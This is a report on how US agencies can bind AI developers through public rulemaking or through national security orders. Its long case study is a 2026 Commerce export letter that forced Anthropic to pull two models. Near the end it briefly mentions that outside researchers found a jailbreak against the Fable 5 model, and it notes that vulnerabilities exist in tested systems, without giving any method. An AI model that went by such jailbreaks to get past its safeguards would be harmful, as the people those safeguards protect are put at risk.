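# Speed and accountability when national security authorities regulate AI

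## Two ways to bind an AI developer

The United States government has two broad ways to impose legal duties on a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). An agency can write a regulation in public under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. An official can also use a national security power to issue an order to a particular company. A regulation usually takes months or years to write, and the companies it covers can challenge it in court. An order can bind a company on the day it arrives, and judicial review of whether the order is lawful is often narrow and sometimes barely available.

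In 2026 the government issued orders on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) that the Secretary of Defense announced in February that the department would designate Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk, and that a Commerce Department order in June led the company to disable two new models for all its customers.

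Either way, the government needs statutory authority. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary review of frontier models and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. A critic of the administration argues in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the President could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute. Officials have therefore used laws that Congress wrote mainly for other purposes, such as controlling exports and buying military supplies.

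### Rulemaking under the APA

The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the steps of notice-and-comment rulemaking in section 553. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and either give its proposed terms or describe the issues. Work inside the agency begins long before the notice, according to Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a chapter of an open law textbook.

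Developers, their rivals, their customers, university laboratories and any other interested persons can then submit written data, views or arguments. The agency may hold an oral hearing but usually need not, and section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period. After considering the comments, the agency issues a final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. In practice these statements are often long, because courts check that they answer the serious objections. The rule ordinarily cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. Any interested person can later petition the agency to amend or repeal it.

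Section 553 also has large exceptions. It does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to matters relating to government contracts. An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause" if it explains in the rule why the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A public rule can therefore take effect quickly. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips that took effect on publication, with comments due 60 days later (BIS, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

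A company that objects to a final rule can sue. Section 706 (*Scope of review*, 2011) requires the court to set aside agency action that breaches the Constitution, exceeds the agency's statutory power or skips a required procedure. The court decides questions of law for itself, and since 2024 it no longer has to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. It must also set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and much of the litigation over regulations is about whether a rule fits that description.

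Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge examines the agency's reasoning rather than the wisdom of the rule, and defers considerably to the agency on technical questions. The agency must show that it looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem, and reached a conclusion that follows from what it found. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

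Suppose an agency with the necessary power required developers to run a particular test for hacking ability before they release a model. A developer might comment that the test gives the same score to harmless and dangerous models. If the agency answered with data, a court would probably uphold the rule, even if the judge found the developer's data more persuasive. If the agency ignored the comment, the developer would have a strong case against the rule.

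The court judges all this on the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. Government lawyers cannot defend a rule with a justification they thought of during the lawsuit. Under section 706, the court reviews "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party" (GovInfo). Courts do not fully agree on what the whole record includes, and Gavoor (2018) notes that its contents can decide a case. Developers can therefore also use the comment period to put evidence in the record for a judge to see later.

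### Orders under national security powers

An order takes fewer steps. An official or a small group of officials concludes that a product, supplier or transaction poses a security risk. The evidence may be classified. The official signs an order naming the company, which must comply when it receives the order or from a date the order sets. The government often publishes neither the order nor its reasons.

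Export control has an especially quick version of this, the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without notice and comment, and BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

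Section 706 of the APA covers agency action in general, including orders to a single company, and a federal judge in California relied on it in part when striking down one of the Defense Department's two designations of Anthropic. But Congress has exempted many security orders from ordinary review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind BIS's controls, exempts most of those controls from the APA, including both section 706 and the comment procedure. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or ask for ultra vires review, which is limited to official action plainly beyond the power a statute gives.

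### Measuring speed and accountability

"Speed" can mean two things. Time to effect is the time from the government's decision to act until the action binds someone. Time to correction is the time from a mistaken or unlawful order until the government withdraws it or a court suspends or strikes it down. A power can be fast on one measure and slow on the other. A wrong order may cost a company little if it is corrected in three days, but could ruin the company if correcting it takes a year-long lawsuit.

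Public rules need correcting too. In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. BIS never enforced the rule, so the delay probably did less harm than one would expect from its length.

The date an order took effect can be unclear. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation of Anthropic on February 27, 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), several agencies began dropping the company's products immediately, although the formal letters were dated March 3. The department had used two statutes. Twenty-seven days after the announcement, on March 26, the judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under one of them, and on August 27 struck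 it down. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute on September 25, so in that court's view there was no error to correct. If officials withdraw an order after private negotiation, nobody may ever rule on whether it was a mistake.

Accountability is a vaguer idea than speed. Five features make it possible to test:

- advance notice: the company learns of the measure before it takes effect
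- stated reasons: the government puts its grounds in writing, in enough detail for the company to dispute them
- a chance to answer: the company can put evidence and arguments to the person deciding, before the measure binds or very soon afterwards
- an independent reviewer: someone who does not answer to the deciding official, normally a judge, can examine the decision
- a remedy: the reviewer can suspend or cancel the measure, or order other relief

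Full notice-and-comment rulemaking provides all five. Section 553 requires the agency to give notice, take comments and state its reasons, and section 706 lets a court set the rule aside. That remedy may still come late, since a rule can stay in force during the case.

Orders vary much more, and a feature can be present in a weak form. Anthropic received written reasons for its designation, for example, but Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that the determination was dated March 3 and reached the company on March 19, ten days after it had filed its lawsuits. After the June export order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the same features. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked when the government had first raised its concerns, whether the developer had seen the factual basis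 and had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on restoring access.

### The powers in outline

Six powers matter most for AI developers. They differ in who decides and in whom they can bind.

| Power | Who decides | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls (ECRA) | Commerce Department, through BIS | Anyone who exports controlled items or technology, or one company by letter |
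| Voluntary pre-release review (Executive Order 14409) | Director of the National Security Agency, on which models qualify | Nobody formally; developers choose whether to join |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | The President, after declaring a national emergency | People and companies under US jurisdiction, in transactions with foreigners |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | The committee reviews; the President can block a deal | Parties to a foreign investment in a US business |
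| Supply chain exclusion | Secretary of Defense or another agency head | Agencies and their contractors, which must keep the supplier out of covered systems |
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | The President | US businesses whose goods or services the government needs for national defence |

Export controls, IEEPA and CFIUS all depend on the presence of a foreign recipient, counterparty or investor. That is a weak limit for frontier developers, because they have users abroad and foreign staff at home, and export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein notes, so a restriction on foreigners ended up applying to everyone.

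Supply chain exclusion works through the government's own purchasing and does not in itself stop a company from selling to the public. The Defense Production Act allows the President to require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That power is temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The stopgap funding law containing the extension took effect in September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

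### The dispute

People who favour orders first point out that a company can release a model to the public in a day, while a dangerous ability or a hole in its safeguards may come to light only afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving, but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued its order three days after Anthropic released its models, which is too short a time for an ordinary comment period. A public notice describing the weakness could also help attackers find it. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials can also follow an urgent order with a published rule once they have worked out which technical features worry them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced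 AI Models* (2026) makes this point about the June order.

Opponents answer that unreviewed power over a major industry invites error, favouritism and retaliation. An official who hears from one side, and need not publish the evidence, can misjudge a technical question without anyone catching it. The Just Security essay warns that wide discretion lets an administration reward allies and punish enemies, and that large companies with access to the White House may prefer this to general rules. Secrecy adds to these concerns. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found discontent among smaller AI companies. On retaliation, the judge in California held that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's free speech rights under the First Amendment,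 but the appeals court ruled for the department on its other designation.

The camps agree on more than their dispute suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote days before the June order that the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks, after a third-party assessment and with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein, who finds the legal basis for the order plausible, wants Congress to write standards and a defined process. Much of the disagreement is over what the government must show before it acts, how soon someone independent must check it, and which mistake is harder to undo. Nobody can recall a working cyberweapon once it has spread, and a company may not win back the customers it loses during a mistaken ban.

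## How long rulemaking takes, and its faster forms

The case for security orders rests partly on the belief that rulemaking is too slow for AI. Agencies publish their proposed and final rules in the Federal Register, so the time between the two is easy to measure, but the start of work on a rule is harder to date. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking formally starts.

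### Measured durations

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 rules from start to finish. Eight offices in four agencies had issued the rules between January 2006 and May 2008, and GAO chose two at random from each office. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from eight months for a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on electronic shareholder forums to almost 14 years for a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on prescription drug labels.

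The averages below, in years, come from GAO's timelines for four rules at each agency.

| Agency | Start to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| FDA | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

GAO acknowledged that the sixteen rules cannot represent the 2,000 or more that agencies issue every year. The start dates are also the agencies' own estimates. Still, at the EPA and the FDA, most of the rulemaking time passed before the public saw a proposal, so cutting the comment period would have saved these agencies little time.

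White House review also accounts for only a small part of the delay. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant draft rules from most agencies, typically in about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) put formal review at 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules, roughly those with the largest effects on the economy. Officials told GAO that complex subjects, changing priorities and layers of review slow a rule down. A deadline from Congress or a court can speed it up.

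Later counts vary with the rules they include. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), from a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, reported that economically significant rules took an average of 2.4 years over about two decades. The average rose to 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 for those finished in the first part of 2016. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?*, from a libertarian think tank, reported a median of 13 months. That median includes some rules that agencies finished instantly, and times differed widely between agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued just four rules in the period Cato examined, and they took an average of ten years each.

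### The ossification dispute

Administrative lawyers use the term "ossification" for the theory that courts, Congress and the White House have placed so many demands on rulemaking that agencies take too long to make rules, abandon them, or avoid starting them. Courts get most of the blame, because an agency may write hundreds of pages to satisfy them.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested the theory on 2,718 final rules from the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990. Supporters of the theory say ossification began in the mid-1970s, so the Yackees compared proposals from before 1976 with later ones. In the early period the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, and 90% within a year. In the later period it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90%.

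Rulemaking did slow down, but the department was also producing over 50% more rules a year, and it still finished 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before. The Yackees judged the evidence of serious or widespread ossification to be weak, since most rules took less than a year even in the later period. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010), an earlier study of all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, although the effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged.

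Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had counted mostly routine rules, and that by measuring from the proposal they had left out the years agencies spend preparing one that can survive in court. He argued that ossification affects only high-stakes, controversial rules, of which there are about a hundred a year. He cited a study of 90 EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, in which the agency took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. If Interior's rules followed the same ratio, a rule counted as taking two years would have taken six to eight in total.

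That last step is a guess, because the EPA rules set emission standards for toxic air pollutants, and a rule about grazing or national parks may need far less preparation. Pierce also conceded that most studies of high-stakes rules had each looked at only one or a few of them. For contested technical rules, though, the Yackees' data partly support Pierce. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but slightly under 60% of its endangered-species rules, which can depend on complex science and attract political opposition. A rule on frontier models would probably face both difficulties.

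### Four AI-related rules

BIS wrote four rules in 2024 and January 2025 that concern AI developers or products that contain AI. It took only one of them from a proposal through comments to a final version.

| Rule | First public text | Final version | What comments changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers | Early notice, September 2021; proposal, January 29, 2024 | None by January 2025 | No final text to change | Unfinished when the administration changed |
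| Reports by AI developers | Proposal, September 11, 2024 | None by January 2025 | No final text to change | Unfinished when the administration changed |
| Connected vehicles | Early notice, March 1, 2024; proposal, September 26, 2024 | January 16, 2025 | Left out heavy vehicles; exempted some older software | Took effect March 17, 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025, already in force | None | Nothing | Dropped May 13, 2025; formally rescinded November 19, 2026 |

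The cloud proposal would have made US cloud computing companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when a customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump ordered the identity checks on January 19, 2021, and gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule, but the department took three years. President Biden ordered the reports on AI training in October 2023, and BIS proposed them within about three months. In November 2026, BIS instead used export controls to deal with part of the same problem, foreign companies' remote use of American chips.

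The developer-reporting proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which has its own comment procedure. It would have required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report every quarter on their plans, security measures and safety test results. Comments closed after 30 days. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

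The connected-vehicle rule bans the import and sale of cars that contain certain communication or automated-driving technology with ties to China or Russia. BIS issued the final rule 112 days after proposing it and ten and a half months after first requesting comments. In response to carmakers and others, BIS left out heavy trucks and buses and let manufacturers keep some software from before March 2026. BIS sought public comment before finalizing the rule even though its legal basis was IEEPA, an emergency power.

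The AI Diffusion Rule had no such first round. The Federal Register record lists its effective date as January 13, two days before publication (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 2025). Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it. The record lists 67 comments, but BIS never revised the rule in response. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)).

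Formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent OIRA a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). An official told Reuters that the text had never got beyond an early draft (Tom's Hardware, *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). In May 2026, GAO decided that the announcement a year earlier had only begun the rescission, and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

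The Diffusion Rule contained an export classification for the weights of some advanced models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats that classification as unavailable when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026. According to GAO, the classification was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it. A developer could not have learned from the published regulations that month which controls the government meant to apply.

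### Lawful short cuts

Courts can reject an agency's claim that it had good cause to skip notice and comment, and the federal appeals court in Washington reads the exception narrowly. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), it decided the question without deferring to the agency and struck down an interim rule on captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. The Federal Communications Commission had argued that the fund paying for the service was about to run short. The judges accepted that a financial emergency could be good cause, but found too little evidence of one.

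The same court has been more willing to let agencies skip public comment when they cite security risks. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) it upheld rules that let aviation officials revoke the licences of pilots whom the government considered a threat. The government had issued the rules without first seeking public comment, 16 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the court accepted that delay could expose people to an imminent hazard. For an AI rule, evidence of a particular weakness that attackers could soon exploit would probably count for much more than the general observation that models improve quickly.

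Agencies regularly use the exception for important rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) identified 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for 82, and most often wrote that waiting would be contrary to the public interest. The pandemic raised the total, and in ordinary years agencies issued between two and ten major rules without a proposal.

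An agency can put an interim final rule into effect first and take comments afterwards. Courts have no separate test for such rules, so the agency still needs good cause or another exemption to skip advance comment. The Supreme Court made the form more useful in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), which held that an interim rule can serve as the proposal for a later final rule if it contains the information a proposal must have. The Court also held that judges should not ask whether officials kept an open mind while reading the comments.

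Agencies often issue no final rule after an interim one. Of the 116 interim rules in GAO's review, agencies asked for comments on 115 but did not follow 64 (55%) with a final rule. Such a rule can stay in force indefinitely. The people it affects have had a chance to object, but the agency has not had to answer them in a final rule. When agencies did issue a final rule, they discussed the comments in 49 of 52 cases.

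The exemption for military and foreign affairs functions is rarer, and only three of the 116 rules relied on it. Courts generally ask whether a rule clearly and directly involves such a function. For foreign affairs, several also ask whether public procedures would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York found that such consequences would follow from public procedures for a programme that required men from certain countries to register with immigration authorities after the September 11 attacks. The court reasoned that a public debate could have revealed intelligence, offended the countries concerned and slowed the response to a threat.

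In *Independent Guard Association of Nevada v. O'Leary* (1995), the appeals court for the western states rejected the government's use of the military exemption for civilian contractors guarding a nuclear test site, because a connection to defence was not enough. By the same reasoning, an agency could not call a rule for commercial AI developers a military function merely because the armed forces also use their models.

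The government has interpreted the foreign affairs exemption broadly. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. Judges do not have to accept his determination, but an agency could cite it to justify skipping public comment on a rule about foreign access to AI models.

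The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely needs these arguments because of ECRA's exemption from the APA, but it asked for comments on its November 2026 chip rule anyway. BIS released the text on November 15 alongside its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule was in force four days later and imposed new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026)).

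Speed of this kind reduces accountability. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Companies therefore sent their comments to an agency that, by its own account, had not written the rule.

### Rules and the pace of model releases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later, in November. None of the 16 rules in GAO's 2009 study was completed that quickly. An average rulemaking, at four years, would span nine or ten such intervals. Even the connected-vehicle rule, which moved quickly, took twice as long as the gap between the two models, counting from the first public notice. An interim final rule can bind companies well within a release cycle if officials have already worked out its contents.

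The comparison matters less if a rule does not depend on a particular model. The June 2026 order named two Anthropic products, so on its face it did not cover a successor with a different name. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers. Metaverse Law explains that it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they build safety, security and testing standards into their models. That duty also covers the models they release later. Senate Bill 53 is a statute, but an agency with the necessary power could write a rule the same way.

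A rule can define the models it covers in several ways, and some definitions go out of date faster than others. The developer-reporting proposal used the amount of computation in training. A company can calculate that figure in advance and an inspector can check it, but it becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computation. A rule could instead cover any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help, which would match the risk more closely. But somebody has to choose a test for that ability, and a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones may be useless five months later.

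An agency could keep the general standard in the rule and put the list of tests in technical guidance, which it can revise without notice and comment. But if officials treated the guidance as binding, developers could fairly complain that the agency had imposed a requirement without going through the public procedure.

Procedural requirements probably stay usable longest. A requirement to test a model before release, protect its weights and report serious incidents would have applied to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 without amendment. To deal with a model already on sale that officials thought was dangerous, the rule would also need to give someone the power to suspend access and state which findings justify using it.

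### Rescission and unfinished rules

A new administration can delay or withdraw even a carefully drafted rule. GAO noted in 2009 that, since 1948, agencies had issued more rules in an outgoing administration's last months every time the White House changed parties. Since 1981, each incoming administration of a different party had asked agencies to delay late rules so that it could reconsider them. In 2021 the Labor Department withdrew a visa rule before it was published, although the previous administration had announced it as final and sent it to the Federal Register, according to the summary of a later court case in Hall Approved (2025).

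Once a rule under the APA is final, officials ordinarily have to give notice, take comments and offer good reasons before they can repeal it. But they can get much of the same result by not enforcing the rule, as BIS did with the Diffusion Rule. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that GAO classed the instruction not to enforce it as itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. BIS had not sent the instruction to Congress. By the time GAO reached its decision, exporters had been ignoring the Diffusion Rule for about a year with the government's permission.

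The White House has also tried to make formal repeal faster. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal certain regulations without notice and comment wherever the good cause exception allowed. If courts accept many of those repeals, a company that spent two years arguing for a workable rule could lose it without a chance to comment.

Opponents of rulemaking can fairly say that it offers AI developers less stability than its supporters claim. But orders are hardly more durable, since the official who signs one can usually withdraw it without anyone else's approval. A rule issued late in an administration can also survive. BIS published the connected-vehicle rule in the last week of the Biden administration, one day after the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration let it take effect. Two rounds of public comment may have helped, but broad bipartisan support for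 keeping Chinese technology out of American cars may have mattered more.

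## Export control letters and the June 2026 order against two AI models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new AI models away from foreigners. It withdrew the order after 18 days, which was shorter than the 30-day comment period on BIS's 2024 proposal on reporting by AI developers. The department issued the order through an is-informed letter. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but had never used one to restrict an AI model.

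### How an is-informed letter works

BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list goods, software and technology that need a licence for some destinations. Companies can usually export other items without a licence, unless they know of a forbidden use or user, or BIS has sent them an is-informed letter.

The letter to Anthropic relied on section 744.22 of the regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence. Under the text on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, officials can add a licence requirement by amending the regulations, publishing a separate notice in the Federal Register, or notifying a company individually.

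Section 744.22 does not specify who must sign. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a neighbouring section on certain cameras and related equipment was stricter. It required notice to come from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or at that official's direction. Officials could give notice orally if they followed up in writing within two working days. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic himself.

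The letter can be brief. BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that the exports will go to a military-intelligence user or be put to a military-intelligence use in certain countries, and tell the company which exports now need a licence. Section 744.22 does not require BIS to describe its evidence, hear from the company first or consult another department.

After receiving the letter, the company has to apply for a licence to resume exports, and BIS reviews applications under this section "with a presumption of denial". Other departments review licence applications but don't have to approve letters, so a company may have to satisfy more officials to get a licence than were needed to impose the requirement.

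Few companies would test an order's legality by ignoring it, because ECRA makes it unlawful to violate an order under the statute and the penalties are large. A legal blog, Smart Legal AI's *What the BIS Export License Framework Actually Requires* (2026), puts the maximum civil penalty at about $365,000 per transaction and the maximum criminal penalty at $1 million per count and 20 years in prison. If BIS counted each foreign customer as a separate transaction, a developer with a thousand such customers could face about $365 million in civil penalties.

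Section 4821 of ECRA, as published on GovInfo, exempts functions under the statute from the APA provisions in sections 551, 553 to 559, and 701 to 706 of title 5. Sections 701 to 706 make up the APA's entire chapter on judicial review. The exemption has two exceptions, both about penalties. The department must offer a company a hearing before imposing a civil fine, but not before issuing the order that the company could be fined for breaking.

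Congress also gets less notice of letters than of rules. Section 4821 requires the President to notify one Senate and one House committee before amending the export regulations, and to explain the change. A letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so officials can apparently send one without telling either committee.

### The letters to Nvidia

Most "is-informed" letters stay private, but listed companies have to tell investors about large losses, which is how two letters to the chip designer Nvidia became public.

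In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that a government letter, citing a risk of military use, required it to obtain a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia warned that this could affect about $400 million of sales in one quarter. Six weeks after the letter, BIS issued a public rule that restricted advanced chips from every supplier. Just Security notes that such letters often precede broader public restrictions. In 2022 the letter restricted Nvidia's sales while officials finished the rule.

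Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that fell within the published limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 also needed a licence, and Nvidia announced charges of up to $5.5 billion. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) cites the 2025 correspondence as part of BIS's growing use of such letters.

The administration changed course that summer. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it they would grant licences. In August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales. Lawyers questioned the arrangement, because ECRA forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

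The 2025 deal is the more worrying precedent for AI developers. Officials could lift the requirement whenever they chose, so they could also negotiate a price for lifting it. Both Nvidia letters were still narrower than the one to Anthropic, because they covered named chips going to a few destinations.

### Emerging technologies and section 4817

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic also cited section 4817 of ECRA, on "emerging and foundational technologies". Subsection (b) directs the Commerce Secretary to control such technologies and expressly allows interim controls, such as a notice informing someone that they need a licence. At first sight, this describes an is-informed letter.

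But subsection (b) applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". In the full text on GovInfo, subsection (a) sets up an identification process that the President leads with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. Participants must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

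On the plainest reading, officials must identify a technology and take public comments. They can then control it by letter while they write a full regulation. They cannot have completed the first two steps for Anthropic's two models specifically, because the models were three days old.

The department could reply by pointing to some broader category of technology that it had identified earlier. It could also argue that interim controls would be of little use against a sudden danger if a comment period always had to come first. That is a fair policy point, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "identified". Section 4821 does not solve the problem either, because it removes the APA's comment procedure but leaves ECRA's own in place.

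On June 18, four Members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to bypass that process. They also asked whether the department relied on section 4813(a)(15), a more general power to inform individual exporters that they need a licence. If that power and section 744.22 can support the order without section 4817, a mistake about section 4817 might not invalidate the order.

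Section 4817 also bars the Secretary from using subsection (b) to control technology described in section 1702(b) of IEEPA, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a limit that IEEPA has and the export regulations lack. That is too broad, since Congress wrote it into section 4817. Whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials is still unsettled.

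### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

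Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appeared in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

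"Foreign person" covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's staff. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone by midnight.

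The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, was among those that lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16.

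Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, to those organizations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organizations at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, stayed offline.

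On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic, listed in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government, objected that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

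The commitment on future releases went well beyond repairing Fable 5. To impose a similar duty on developers by regulation, an agency would ordinarily have had to propose the terms and answer comments from the whole industry. The department instead obtained the commitment from one company while two of that company's products were off the market.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Both sides agree that outside researchers had found one for Fable 5. Anthropic identifies them as researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic.

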